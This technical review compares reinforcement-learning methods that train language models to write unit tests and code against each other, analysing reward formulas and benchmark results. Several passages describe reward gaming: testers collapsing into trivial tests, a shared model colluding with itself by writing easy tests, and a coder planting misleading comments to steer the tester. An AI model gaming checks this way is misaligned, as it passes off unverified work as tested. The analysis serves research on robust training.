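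In one experiment, the validity part was the share of a suite's tests that were valid, without the minimum of 12 in the denominator, and the tester shrank its suites to the two or three basic examples in the problem statement. Two valid copied tests would earn the full 0.15, while 12 tests with 57% validity would earn 0.086. The difference equals the reward for catching about six tenths of a faulty program, so copying gives a higher total reward whenever the examples already catch most of the faulty programs. With the minimum restored, two valid tests earn only 0.025. The reward formulas predict this kind of trivial-test outcome, and it occurred despite a trusted reference solution and an 85% weight on catching faults.

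### Training the coder on generated tests

The coder trained in the second phase solved 15.3% of the TACO evaluation tasks with a single attempt. Lee and colleagues compared it with the same model trained in three other ways:

- Reinforcement learning on ground-truth tests reached 15.9%.
- Reinforcement learning on tests written by GPT-4o levelled off below 12%.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions reached only 3.6%.

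According to the project's web page, *UTRL* (2026), the coder performs as well as one trained on ground-truth tests. The gap is 0.6 points, or about six tasks, so the claim is reasonable for this model and dataset.

The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret. UTRL removes invalid tests before it computes the coder's reward, but the paper doesn't report doing the same for GPT-4o's tests. If those tests were unfiltered, some of the gap of more than three points comes from filtering with the reference solution rather than from a better tester. Access to correct programs isn't enough by itself, since using the solutions to check tests helped this model but fine-tuning on them made it worse.

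### Successive rounds

The tester's reward fell from 0.63 to 0.37 between rounds partly because the coder made fewer mistakes. Dividing the reward by the share of programs that were wrong gives a rough estimate of the share of faulty programs the test suites caught. The original coder was wrong on about 92% of attempts, so the first-round tester caught about two thirds of the faulty programs. The updated coder was wrong on about 85%, and the same tester caught only about 44% of those. By the end of the second round, the tester caught about 53%.

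The scores before and after that last rise can be compared fairly because the coder didn't change during the phase. The rise shows that the suites caught more faults, but a suite can do so with stricter tests or with more valid ones. Lee and colleagues don't report validity for each round. The tester's validity was 57.2% after 50 steps, the length of the first round, and a curve from a run of more than 150 steps ends above 65%. So there is no sign that validity fell, and some of the second-round gain may come from more accurate test outputs. The paper doesn't measure how many faulty programs a single valid test rejects.

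The second round raised best-of-32 accuracy for all four coding models, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The first round had raised it more. With Qwen3-8B programs, accuracy went from 9.8% to 13.8% in the first round and to 14.9% in the second. The first-round tester was already better than GPT-4.1 at selecting programs from every coding model, although the coder it trained against had never been updated.

In the second round, the tester faced an updated coder, but it also trained for over three times as many steps and at five times the learning rate. Its reward against the original coder had levelled off after about 50 steps, with a reported further gain of only about 0.02, compared with 0.07 against the updated coder. This suggests that the updated coder's harder programs helped. But the paper doesn't give best-of-N results for a tester that kept training against the original coder for the same number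 of steps, so how much they helped is unknown.

Other runs show how much UTRL can achieve without updating the coder. The Qwen3-14B tester and a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tester each trained for a single round of 100 steps. Lee and colleagues trained the smaller tester on 4,500 CodeContests tasks to compare it with CURE's model of the same size. Among Qwen3-8B programs, the UTRL tester picked a correct program for 14.1% of tasks, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. Among Qwen3-14B programs, it did so for 15.9%, compared with 12.7%. Alternating training can't explain the advantage, because the coder wasn't updated. The advantage could come from the reference solution, from rewarding whole suites, or from writing the tests together, whereas CURE samples them separately. Fidelity was nearly equal, at 0.593 for UTRL and 0.576 for CURE, so UTRL's advantage was mainly in identifying the best programs.

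Lee and colleagues extended the main experiment to a third round and saw no notable improvement in the discrimination reward. They don't report validity or program selection for that round. The tester still had faults to find, since about 85% of the coder's programs were wrong before the round began and the suites missed nearly half of those. They suspect that a larger tester could keep improving for more rounds, but their 14-billion-parameter run lasted only one round. Testers of this kind may also be unable to catch some faults. For example, a program can fail a competition problem because it is too slow on a list of 100,000 numbers, and a model that has to write out every input can't produce that test.

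## Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

Wang and colleagues released Code-A1 in March 2026. Unlike UTRL, it updates both models at every step and shows the tester each program its tests are meant to break. If a test's expected output is wrong, Code-A1 keeps the input and replaces the output with the reference solution's instead of discarding the test.

### One training step

Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the tester to write each test as a one-line Python assertion. Reinforcement learning then runs for 111 steps over 9,688 difficult questions. For each question, a step works as follows:

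1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester writes eight suites of five tests. Its prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", even if the program is correct, and asks for inputs that hit gaps in its logic.
3. The reference solution runs on each input. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system counts the test as invalid but corrects it and keeps it. Tests that crash the reference solution or repeat an earlier test in the suite also count as invalid, and the system drops them.
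4. Each program runs on the tests written for it, along with tests for the same question that earlier programs failed. Code-A1 keeps those older tests in a store called the Mistake Book.
5. GRPO updates both models. The coder learns from all eight programs. The tester learns from the suites for only one program, the one whose suites differ most in reward.

Since each program faces its own tests, two programs with the same bug can get different scores if the tester finds the bug in one and misses it in the other. If each input has a single right output, a correct program passes all its tests, so GRPO still favours correct programs over ones that fail a test, but it ranks faulty programs more noisily than it would with a complete execution matrix.

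### What each test earns

The coder's reward depends on two pass rates, one on stored tests and one on new tests:

*R*_C = *f*(*P*_hist, *P*_new).

The tester's reward is a weighted sum of validity and difficulty:

*R*_T = *α* · Valid + (1 − *α*) · Adv.

Valid measures how many of the tester's predicted outputs are correct, and Adv rises as the program fails more tests. The main runs use *α* = 0.5.

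In the simplest case, the tester writes one test and the store is empty. The coder then earns 1 if its program passes and 0 if it fails, and Adv is the reverse. The table applies this to the second-largest-value task. Program C is faulty because it doesn't remove duplicates, and Program A is correct.

| Test as written | Valid | Adv against C | Tester's reward against C | Tester's reward against A |
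|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third test, the expected output is the same wrong answer that Program C gives, so C would pass without the correction. The reference solution changes the expected output to 3, so C fails, and the tester gets half the reward because its input was good but its prediction was wrong. Program A is correct and passes every corrected test, so the tester can earn only the validity half of the reward against it.

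The reward and the reference solution therefore block different failures. The Adv term discourages trivial tests because it is twice as large for the first test as for the second. The reference solution stops impossible tests, and tests that share the code's mistake, from reaching the coder. It would do so even if *α* were zero, so the coder is protected from wrong outputs without the validity term. That term trains the tester to predict outputs correctly, which matters when someone later uses the tester without a reference solution.

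The reward doesn't always favour difficult inputs, though. Suppose the tester predicts the output of an easy input correctly with probability *q*_e and that of a hard input with probability *q*_h. The easy input never exposes a bug, and the hard one makes the program fail with probability *c*. The hard input earns more on average when

(1 − *α*)*c* > *α*(*q*_e − *q*_h).

At *α* = 0.5, a hard input earns more reward than an easy one only if *c* exceeds the accuracy the tester gives up by choosing it. If the tester is right 90% of the time on easy inputs and 40% on hard ones, a hard input has to break the program more than half the time. As the coder improves, *c* falls and easy inputs become the better choice. A white-box tester can adapt to each program, using a hard input where it spots a bug and an easy one where the code looks right.

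Code-A1 partly offsets this shift by training the tester on the suites whose rewards vary most. These will usually be suites written for a faulty program, because the tester's reward ranges from 0 to 1 against a faulty program but only from 0 to 0.5 against a correct one. When all eight programs are correct, the tester can learn only from differences in validity, and GRPO magnifies even small ones.

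The column for Program A also assumes that the reference solution's answer is the only acceptable one. The task doesn't define the second-largest distinct value of [5, 5]. If the reference solution returns None and Program A raises an error, Program A fails the corrected test, and the tester earns at least 0.5 for an input the task doesn't cover. A white-box tester can find such inputs by reading how a program handles unusual cases. Code-A1's own example, finding distinct triplets that add up to a target, has a similar ambiguity. The task doesn't specify an order, but the tests require the triplets in the order the reference solution returns them.

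### Whether a single model would collude

Wang and colleagues use two models to avoid the risk of "self-collusion", in which a single white-box model could write easy tests to raise its own reward as a coder.

For this to happen, training has to credit the test-writing role with the coder's success. Suppose a system adds the two rewards together and applies the sum to everything the model writes. With an empty store and a pass rate of *P*, the total is

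*P* + *α* · Valid + (1 − *α*)(1 − *P*) = *α* · Valid + (1 − *α*) + *αP*.

The total reward rises with the pass rate whenever *α* is above zero, so the model earns the most from valid tests that its programs pass. With Program C and *α* = 0.5, the strict test gives the coder 0 and the tester 1, for a total of 1. The trivial test gives them 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so pooling the rewards favors the trivial test even though the tester alone earns more from the strict one.

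If each answer receives only its own role's reward, the strict test still earns 1 and the trivial one 0.5, even when the same model writes both the tests and the program. An update that made easy tests more likely would then lower the tester's reward. Coder updates can still change how a shared model writes tests, but the coder's reward does not specifically favor easy tests.

The coder could also influence the tester through the program itself. A comment claiming that the input never contains repeated values might steer the tester away from the bug in Program C, and the coder's reward would then reinforce such comments. Code-A1's separate weights don't prevent this, because its tester also reads the program.

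Whether to pool rewards is also a separate choice from whether to share model weights. The documentation for PettingLLMs, software for training several language-model agents together, gives an example coder and tester configuration that puts a weight of 0.7 on global rewards, which include the test pass rate, and adds separate rewards for each role. The PettingLLMs training scripts cover both one shared model and two models. Two separate models could learn to favour easy tests if their rewards are pooled, while one shared model might not if each role has its own reward.

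In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call the same drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse", but trace it to rewards based on which programs a test accepts. Their system, CoVer, trains one model in both roles and normalises each role's rewards separately. It rewards a test only if better programs tend to pass it, and the reward is larger the more the test's results reveal about the programs' scores on ground-truth tests. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote correct programs 35.9% of the time on average across five benchmarks, up from 30.2% before training. This shows that a coder can improve while sharing weights with a tester, but CoVer's tester doesn't see the programs, so a shared white-box tester might still be unsafe.

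None of the Code-A1 experiments shows the predicted collapse. The self-play baseline used one model for both roles, with the same *α* of 0.5, but its tester was given only the task. The appendices describe no white-box version of this baseline, and the launch scripts listed in the code repository are all for the two-model system. One Code-A1 run did drift into trivial tests when *α* was 1, but it used two models, so the cause was the reward rather than shared weights.

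The closest available comparison shows no advantage in separate models either. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Code-A1 tester had no access to the programs, the coder averaged 55.00% on three benchmarks. The self-play model, which was also black-box, averaged 55.88%. These are single runs that also differ in how they match tests to programs, so the gap doesn't prove that one model is better than two, but it suggests that the benefit of Code-A1 comes from white-box access and not from separate weights. Two models would be necessary only if a single white-box model colluded.

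### What happens when parts are removed

The following experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The code average covers HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extended tests, and BigCodeBench, whose problems use a wider range of library functions. The last three columns come from UnLeakedTestBench, a separate benchmark for test writing. The combined score is the share of valid tests multiplied by the mutation score. All figures are percentages.

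| Version | Code average | Valid tests | Mutation score, five tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.21 | 16.29 | 22.30 | 3.63 |
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| Without predicted outputs | 56.59 | 11.18 | 21.72 | 2.43 |
| Without access to the program | 55.00 | 23.77 | 23.52 | 5.59 |
| Without the Mistake Book | 55.78 | 25.50 | 27.41 | 6.99 |

In the version without predicted outputs, the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every expected output. The coder's score fell by less than half a point, but the share of valid tests fell below that of the untrained model. The coder can therefore learn from a tester that never predicts outputs if a reference solution supplies them, but predicting outputs matters for training a tester that can work without one.

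Setting *α* to zero had a similar effect on the tester. Its combined score was 3.94, barely above the untrained model's, and training was unstable. Wang and colleagues report that the tester's output became much more random and that it found difficult tests by chance. At least part of this follows from the formula, because at *α* = 0 a revealing input earns the full reward whatever output the tester predicts, so nothing reinforces a correct prediction.

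At *α* = 1, the tester's reward depends only on validity. The tester converged on trivial tests, and the coder's reward rose because its programs passed them. This is the clearest case of trivial testing in the Code-A1 experiments, and it happened even though a reference solution had corrected every output. Of the *α* values tried, 0.5 gave the best code average and combined test score.

Removing the tester's access to the program lowered the mutation score by about 3 points, the share of valid tests by a similar amount, and the code average by nearly 2 points. Most of the coder's loss was on HumanEval+, where accuracy fell from 72.69% to 68.66%, while on MBPP+ it fell by a third of a point. Seeing the program seems to help the tester find bugs that a general-purpose test would miss, although one training run isn't enough to tell how stable a difference of this size is.

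### The Mistake Book over time

The Mistake Book keeps a list of failed tests for each question, with a counter for each test. The counter goes up by one when a program fails the test and down by one when a program passes it. A test is removed from the list when its counter reaches zero. The next time the question comes up, the coder's new programs are also run on the stored tests with the highest counts.

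Without the Mistake Book, the coder is trained only on the tester's latest tests and can lose habits that earlier tests rewarded but the latest ones no longer check. The code average was 1.2 points lower without it, which fits that explanation. The tester's mutation score was a point higher without it, so the Mistake Book doesn't appear to make the tester stricter.

The curves for stored tests start at step 38 because stored tests can't return until the second pass through the questions. Each step uses 256 questions, so the first 37 steps cover the 9,688 questions once, apart from a small remainder. The full 111 steps make three passes, so training reuses the stored tests for most questions only twice.

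From step 38, the run with the Mistake Book has a lower overall pass rate than the run without it, because adding tests that earlier programs failed makes the test set harder.

The number of tests leaving the store also surges after step 38. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a surge in bug fixes, but before that point the schedule gave stored tests almost no chance to leave. A test can also leave while some of the coder's programs still have the bug. Suppose a stored test has a count of one, and five of the eight new programs pass it while three fail. If the system adds failures and subtracts passes, the count drops below zero and the test leaves.

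Later in training, the number of tests added per step and the number removed move closer together. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium in which the tester finds subtler cases while the coder fixes them, but the curves alone also fit other explanations. Fewer additions could mean that the coder makes fewer mistakes or that the tester finds fewer. If the two numbers match, the store has stopped growing, which would also happen if both were close to zero.

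The reward curves are also limited evidence of test quality. At *α* = 0.5, the coder's reward closely follows that of a coder trained on the dataset's own tests. This shows that the generated tests are about as difficult as the dataset's, but not that they are as good, because two sets of tests can have the same average pass rate while rejecting different programs.

### More accurate tests than self-play, but not stricter ones

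The next table compares the self-play baseline with Code-A1 at each size, with the self-play result first in each cell. "Mutation, one test" and "mutation, five tests" are the benchmark's mut@1 and mut@5 scores.

| Parameters | Code average | Valid tests, out of five | Mutation, one test | Mutation, five tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.88 / 56.95 | 23.39 / 27.05 | 14.82 / 17.31 | 28.91 / 26.41 | 6.76 / 7.14 |
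| 3 billion | 64.67 / 66.15 | 29.64 / 30.86 | 29.66 / 26.44 | 50.92 / 49.56 | 15.09 / 15.29 |
| 7 billion | 70.39 / 70.72 | 35.13 / 37.15 | 31.42 / 35.50 | 55.57 / 53.14 | 19.52 / 19.74 |

Code-A1's coder did better at every size, by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points. Its tester was also more accurate at every size, but with five tests it always caught a smaller share of the faulty programs (the mutation score). Code-A1's combined score is still 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, because its gain in accuracy slightly outweighs its loss in mutation score.

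If the two testers' valid tests were equally strict and varied, the tester with more of them should have caught more faults. At face value, Code-A1's valid tests were either less strict or less varied. The opposed rewards are supposed to make tests harder, but they gave the tester an advantage in accuracy instead.

The scores for smaller suites suggest that similarity between tests explains part of this. With a single test, Code-A1 was ahead of self-play at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Going from one test to five raised its mutation score by 17.6 points at 7 billion, compared with 24.2 for self-play, and by 9.1 points at 1.5 billion, compared with 14.1. So at these two sizes, Code-A1's first test was better but its additional tests added less. At 3 billion parameters, Code-A1 scored lower than self-play with one test and gained slightly more from the additional tests, so overlap between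 tests can't explain that result.

The triplet task shows how such overlap could arise. Tracing the faulty program, which can return the same triplet twice, shows that it passes all eight tests that the tester wrote before training and fails six of the eight written afterwards. All eight later tests are valid. Three of the six successful ones repeat the same idea with different numbers:

- [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1]
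- [−4, 2, 2, 2, 2]
- [−6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]

The tester had learned to target a real weakness, but most of its suite tested only that weakness. Code-A1's reward encourages this because every additional failed test lowers the program's pass rate. UTRL's main reward counts a program as caught only once, however many tests it fails. A suite full of tests for one bug helps correct the program that has it, but mutation testing measures how many different faults a suite can catch.

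The benchmark task also differs from the tester's training task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, built UnLeakedTestBench from 3,909 Python functions with complex branching, leaving out functions whose tests they found in a large public code collection. The model receives a function's source code and writes one test at a time, with instructions to make each different from the previous ones. A test counts as correct if its expected output matches the function's actual output.

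A tester can do well on UnLeakedTestBench by working out what the code actually returns, but in training Code-A1's tester has to work out what a possibly faulty program should return. A tester that copied a program's behaviour would therefore score well on the benchmark and fail in training whenever it copied a bug, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether the tester avoids copying mistakes. The benchmark's functions also contain no planted bugs for the tester to target, because the faulty versions are introduced only after it writes its tests.

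The mutation scores are hard to interpret because they seem inconsistent with the share of valid tests. An invalid test shouldn't count as catching any faulty versions of a function, so with one test per function, the average mutation score shouldn't exceed the share of functions with a valid test. Yet the untrained 3-billion-parameter model wrote a valid first test for 19.8% of functions and had a mutation score of 28.4%. Either the average leaves out some functions without a valid test, or some invalid tests receive credit.

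Both possibilities could inflate the score of the less accurate self-play tester. If the average leaves out functions without valid tests, it excludes more of the functions that are hard for that tester. If invalid tests receive credit, that tester gains more because it writes more of them. The actual difference in strictness may therefore be smaller than the measured difference, or absent.

Chance could also explain the differences between the testers. The evaluation used a tenth of the benchmark, about 391 functions. If scores vary between functions with a standard deviation of 40 points, each average has a standard error of about 2 points, similar to those differences. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because both testers were evaluated on the same functions. Code-A1 also scored lower at all three sizes, which is some evidence of a real difference, though this would happen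 one time in eight by chance.

With five tests, Code-A1's testers had higher mutation scores than the untrained models at all three sizes, by 4.1, 7.0 and 1.9 points. This is evidence that the testers did not collapse into writing trivial tests, but part of the rise could come from more of their tests being valid. At the smallest size, a tester trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 29.45%, above Code-A1's 26.41%, although only 14.76% of its tests were valid. If reinforcement learning started from a similar tester, it nearly doubled the tester's accuracy at that size but lowered its mutation score.

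Having testers choose among the same programs avoids some of these problems. In a best-of-16 experiment with the 3-billion-parameter models, the tester saw only the task, not the programs. With programs from the untrained coder, the untrained tester chose correctly 65.13% of the time and the Code-A1 tester 65.82%. With programs from the Code-A1 coder, they chose correctly 67.45% and 67.81% of the time. Training the tester improved selection only slightly, perhaps because it had learned to find bugs by reading programs, which it couldn't do here. The experiment didn't include the self-play tester, so it doesn't show whether that tester or the Code-A1 tester was stricter.

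Much stronger models can also write tests that are accurate but not strict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined test suites that models wrote from a software specification without seeing the code.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that test suites from Claude Fable 5 accepted a correct human-written implementation 55.9% of the time, the highest rate of four models, but rejected only 13.0% of the wrong implementations. Suites from GLM-5.2 accepted the correct implementation 42.2% of the time and rejected 83.5% of the wrong ones. These figures don't rank the models reliably, because each model's suites were run on its own set of wrong programs, drawn from only 7 to 20 software projects.

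### How much the trusted solutions contribute

In a baseline called Golden Tests, the coder trains on the dataset's own tests, which Wang and colleagues describe as human-annotated, instead of on generated ones. Code-A1's coder beat that baseline by 0.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.0 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 7 billion.

The training questions come from a dataset that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *KodCode* as "fully-synthetic". A pipeline generates the questions, then the solutions and tests, and checks them through a self-verification procedure. Unless Wang and colleagues added human tests that they don't describe, Code-A1 matched machine-generated tests, not human ones.

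A generated reference solution can be wrong and still pass the dataset's check if its generated tests contain the same mistake. Code-A1 would then change valid tests to match the mistake and penalise programs that get the task right. These errors can't inflate the final benchmark scores, which use separate tests, but they could limit how much the coder improves.

Another experiment separates the value of the tests from the value of training the two models together. At 1.5 billion parameters, new coders trained on fixed sets of tests from three different testers:

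| Source of the training tests | Code average |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.21% |
| Untrained tester | 55.40% |
| Tester with supervised fine-tuning | 56.22% |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.23% |
| Code-A1 tester | 56.75% |
| Code-A1, both models training together | 56.95% |

Tests from the untrained tester produced 4.2 of the 5.7 points that Code-A1 gained. Replacing them with fixed tests from the trained tester added another 1.4 points, and letting the tester adapt during training added only 0.2. If the reference solution also corrected the fixed tests, most of the coder's improvement came from ordinary tests with trusted outputs. The opposed rewards would account for a smaller part, and continued competition for almost none at this size.

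### Comparison with CURE's models

Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter coder averaged 70.72% on the three code benchmarks, compared with 68.05% for CURE's 14-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that opposed rewards use parameters more efficiently, but acknowledge that the base models differ. CURE started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct, and Code-A1 from the version specialised for programming. That 7-billion-parameter base model already scored 68.35% before any Code-A1 training, slightly above CURE's larger model.

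The comparison using the smaller model is more favourable to Code-A1. Its 3-billion-parameter base model started at 60.84%, below the 64.33% of CURE's 7-billion-parameter model, and finished at 66.15%. But no version of CURE was trained from the same base, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The head start from specialised training also varies by benchmark. In Nunez and Najafirad's five-benchmark comparison, which includes harder competition problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter programming model averaged 32.5%, the general-purpose one 30.2%, and CURE's model 34.5%.

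On UnLeakedTestBench, Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter tester and CURE's 14-billion-parameter model had almost the same mutation score with five tests, at 53.14% and 53.27%. Code-A1 was again more accurate, with 37.15% of its tests valid, compared with 32.18% of CURE's. CURE's models learned to write tests without seeing any code, so this benchmark, which supplies the code, is closer to Code-A1's training.

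CURE's 4-billion-parameter model has the highest combined score in the comparison, at 21.30, ahead of 19.74 for Code-A1's largest tester. The CURE model's tests were about as accurate, with 36.90% valid, and had a higher mutation score of 57.73%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long reasoning of its base model, Qwen3-4B. Step-by-step reasoning may help a tester predict the outputs of difficult inputs, so that it loses less accuracy when it chooses them.

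## ATGen and Anchored Self-Play: opponents that supply faulty programs

A tester learns to catch the kinds of faults it is trained on. In Code-A1 and UTRL, which train both the coder and the tester, these are the mistakes the coder makes while trying to solve the task. ATGen, which Li and colleagues released in October 2025, searches for faulty programs that the tester's current tests miss. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, from July 2026, trains a model to plant faults that are difficult to repair. In both projects, training on faults written to be difficult was poor preparation for ordinary ones.

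### How ATGen finds harder programs

Li and colleagues collected faulty GPT-4o-mini solutions to 3,000 programming problems from APPS and Codeforces. This gave them 16,822 pairs of a problem and a faulty program for training, and the 911 pairs used for evaluation. Each problem also has a reference solution and human-written tests.

The tester starts as Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and sees both the task and the faulty program. The search for a harder program works as follows:

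1. The tester writes a test for the current program.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives only the task description and writes new solutions, up to a set number of tries.
3. The system looks for a solution that passes the tester's test but fails at least one human-written test.
4. If it finds one, that program replaces the old one in the training data.

Suppose the current program for the second-largest-value task doesn't remove duplicates, and the tester catches it with [5, 5, 3] → 3. A program that skips repeats but initializes both the largest and second-largest values to 0 passes this test and fails on lists of negative numbers, so it qualifies as the replacement. To catch the new program, the tester needs a test such as [−1, −2, −3] → −2.

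In the "adaptive" mode, the system searches only when the tester has caught the current program with a valid test. In the "unconditional" mode, it searches every time, even if the test is wrong. A program can pass a wrong test only by making the same mistake, so if the tester expects 5 for [5, 5, 3], the search returns programs that also ignore the word "distinct", and the tester then practises on them. The tester can't earn reward by repeating the mistake, because the system checks its expected outputs against the reference solution.

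ATGen's code generator is GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights and a fixed prompt. Only the filter changes, although the paper describes the generator as crafting ever harder bugs. The hardest program available is therefore whichever of GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes is hardest to detect, so the method raises the "fixed-difficulty ceiling" without removing it.

An untrained opponent also has the advantage that the tester always has an error to catch, because every program in the training data is faulty. In UTRL and Code-A1, by contrast, the reward for strictness disappears once the coder stops making mistakes.

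### What a test earns

The tester's reward has three parts:

*R* = *w*_acc *R*_acc + *w*_attack *R*_attack + *w*_format *R*_format.

The first part pays for a correct expected output, the second for making the faulty program fail, and the third for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The second part pays only if the expected output is correct. All three weights are equal, so the rewards for a program that doesn't remove duplicates are:

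| Correctly formatted test | Correct output | Catches the bug | Format | Total parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 (strict) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 2 (trivial) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 (wrong, matches the bug) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [4, 9, 7] → 4 (wrong, matches no program) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Once the tester has learned the format, every test gets the format reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The rest of the reward is 2 for a strict test, 1 for a trivial one and 0 for a wrong one.

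ATGen's reward favours easy inputs more than Code-A1's does. In the earlier example, the tester predicts the output correctly 90% of the time on easy inputs, which never expose the bug, and 40% of the time on hard ones. Code-A1's equal weights favour a hard input if it exposes the bug more than half the time, because the tester gets credit for exposing the bug even when its predicted output is wrong. Under ATGen's reward, leaving out the format part, the easy input earns 0.9 on average. The hard one earns 0.4 for correct outputs and at most another 0.4 for exposing the bug, so the easy input always earns more.

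### The conflict between validity and bug-finding

The difficulty behind this calculation is that inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual, which makes their correct outputs hard to predict. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, February 2025) reported this conflict eight months before ATGen. Models wrote tests for 170 subtly faulty programs, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of the trusted tests. In one condition the model saw only the task, and in another it also saw the program and had to write a test that the program would fail. A third used UTGen, the training method the paper introduces. An input is revealing if the faulty program's output differs from the correct one, and a test is usable if it has a revealing input and a correct expected output. All figures are percentages.

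| Model | Condition | Revealing inputs | Correct outputs | Usable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | task only | 26.27 | 57.25 | 13.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | task and program | 39.80 | 40.78 | 14.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | after UTGen training | 41.96 | 58.04 | 20.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | task only | 25.29 | 47.25 | 11.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | task and program | 51.96 | 48.43 | 29.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | after UTGen training | 56.08 | 59.22 | 34.71 |
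| GPT-4o | task only | 23.92 | 57.25 | 17.25 |
| GPT-4o | task and program | 54.51 | 60.39 | 33.33 |

When the 7-billion-parameter model targeted the program's weaknesses, its rate of revealing inputs rose by 13.5 points but its rate of correct outputs fell by 16.5 points, so the share of usable tests hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o found about twice as many revealing inputs and lost no accuracy. The conflict therefore seems to depend on how well a model can work out the correct output for an awkward input, and it may be slight for a strong enough model.

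UTGen uses supervised training. A model alters a correct reference solution to make it faulty, then proposes inputs, and the system keeps those for which the two programs give different outputs. The reference solution provides the expected output, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. For the smaller Qwen model, this training combined the accuracy of the task-only tests with the targeted tests' ability to find bugs.

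Another experiment by Prasad and colleagues shows how much harder it is to predict the outputs of revealing inputs. When they used generated tests to guide debugging, they normally had the model predict each output eight times and took the most common answer. Without this vote, the share of programs that were correct after debugging fell by 4.0 points with task-only tests and by 11.4 points with UTGen's tests.

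Li and colleagues compared different rewards to try to resolve this conflict without an adversary. Besides the two testers already described, they trained a third on all three parts of the reward. The last column is the ratio of usable tests to valid ones.

| Reward | Revealing inputs | Correct outputs | Usable tests | Valid tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs and revealing inputs, paid separately | 62.56% | 44.67% | 30.07% | 67% |
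| Only valid tests that catch the bug | 47.53% | 67.72% | 29.74% | 44% |
| All three parts | 47.09% | 65.64% | 30.29% | 46% |

The third reward also left the share of usable tests near 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that redesigning the reward changes the tester's focus but not how many good tests it writes. The reward in the top row has the same form as Code-A1's, where changing the weight *α* also moves the tester along this trade-off.

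Which tester is more useful depends on whether a trusted reference solution is available. If one is available to correct the expected outputs, as in Code-A1's training, the tester in the top row is much more useful, because 63% of its inputs would expose the bug. Without a reference solution, 55% of the top-row tester's tests would reject a correct program, compared with 32% for the tester rewarded only for valid tests that catch the bug.

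A more recent approach changes the reward partway through training. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reward the tester for any valid test not copied from the task description. Once about 75% of its tests are valid, they reward only valid tests that catch a faulty program. They argue that the first reward alone leads to trivial tests, and that the second is too rare to learn from at the start. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second reward stayed near zero for long periods.

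How serious this sparsity is depends on the starting model. Before ATGen training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote a usable test 6.58% of the time. At that rate, a GRPO group of six tests would contain no usable one about two thirds of the time, and at 1% this would happen 94% of the time. Without a separate first stage, the tester that Li and colleagues rewarded only for usable tests reached the same 30% as the others.

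Xu and colleagues' system also bears on the argument for two models in Code-A1. One model plays both roles, and as a tester it sees the program, an arrangement that Wang and colleagues expected to produce collusion. But the coder's reward comes only from the dataset's tests, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy on the TACO problems rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. When the model's own tests were used to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 35.4%. Choosing with a separate reward model gave 24.9% before training and 31.1% after, so the model's tests were worse than the reward model at first and better after training. These results don't suggest that the tests became trivial.

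### What the adversary added

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues report results with and without the search for harder programs. The last column is again the ratio of usable tests to valid ones.

| Tester | Valid tests | Usable tests | Valid tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% | 57% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.83% | 16.24% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 14.05% | 6.58% | 47% |
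| ATGen 3B, no adversary | 66.95% | 29.96% | 45% |
| ATGen 3B, unconditional | 68.93% | 32.38% | 47% |
| ATGen 3B, adaptive | 70.36% | 30.95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.56% | 14.37% | 54% |
| ATGen 7B, no adversary | 71.56% | 34.02% | 48% |
| ATGen 7B, unconditional | 74.97% | 34.57% | 46% |
| ATGen 7B, adaptive | 74.42% | 36.99% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning without an adversary accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of usable tests by nearly 20 percentage points, and adding the adversary raised it by another 0.6 to 3.0 points, or at most 27 of 911 programs. A difference of about 20 programs between two similar testers could easily arise by chance, although all four versions with the adversary did better than those without it.

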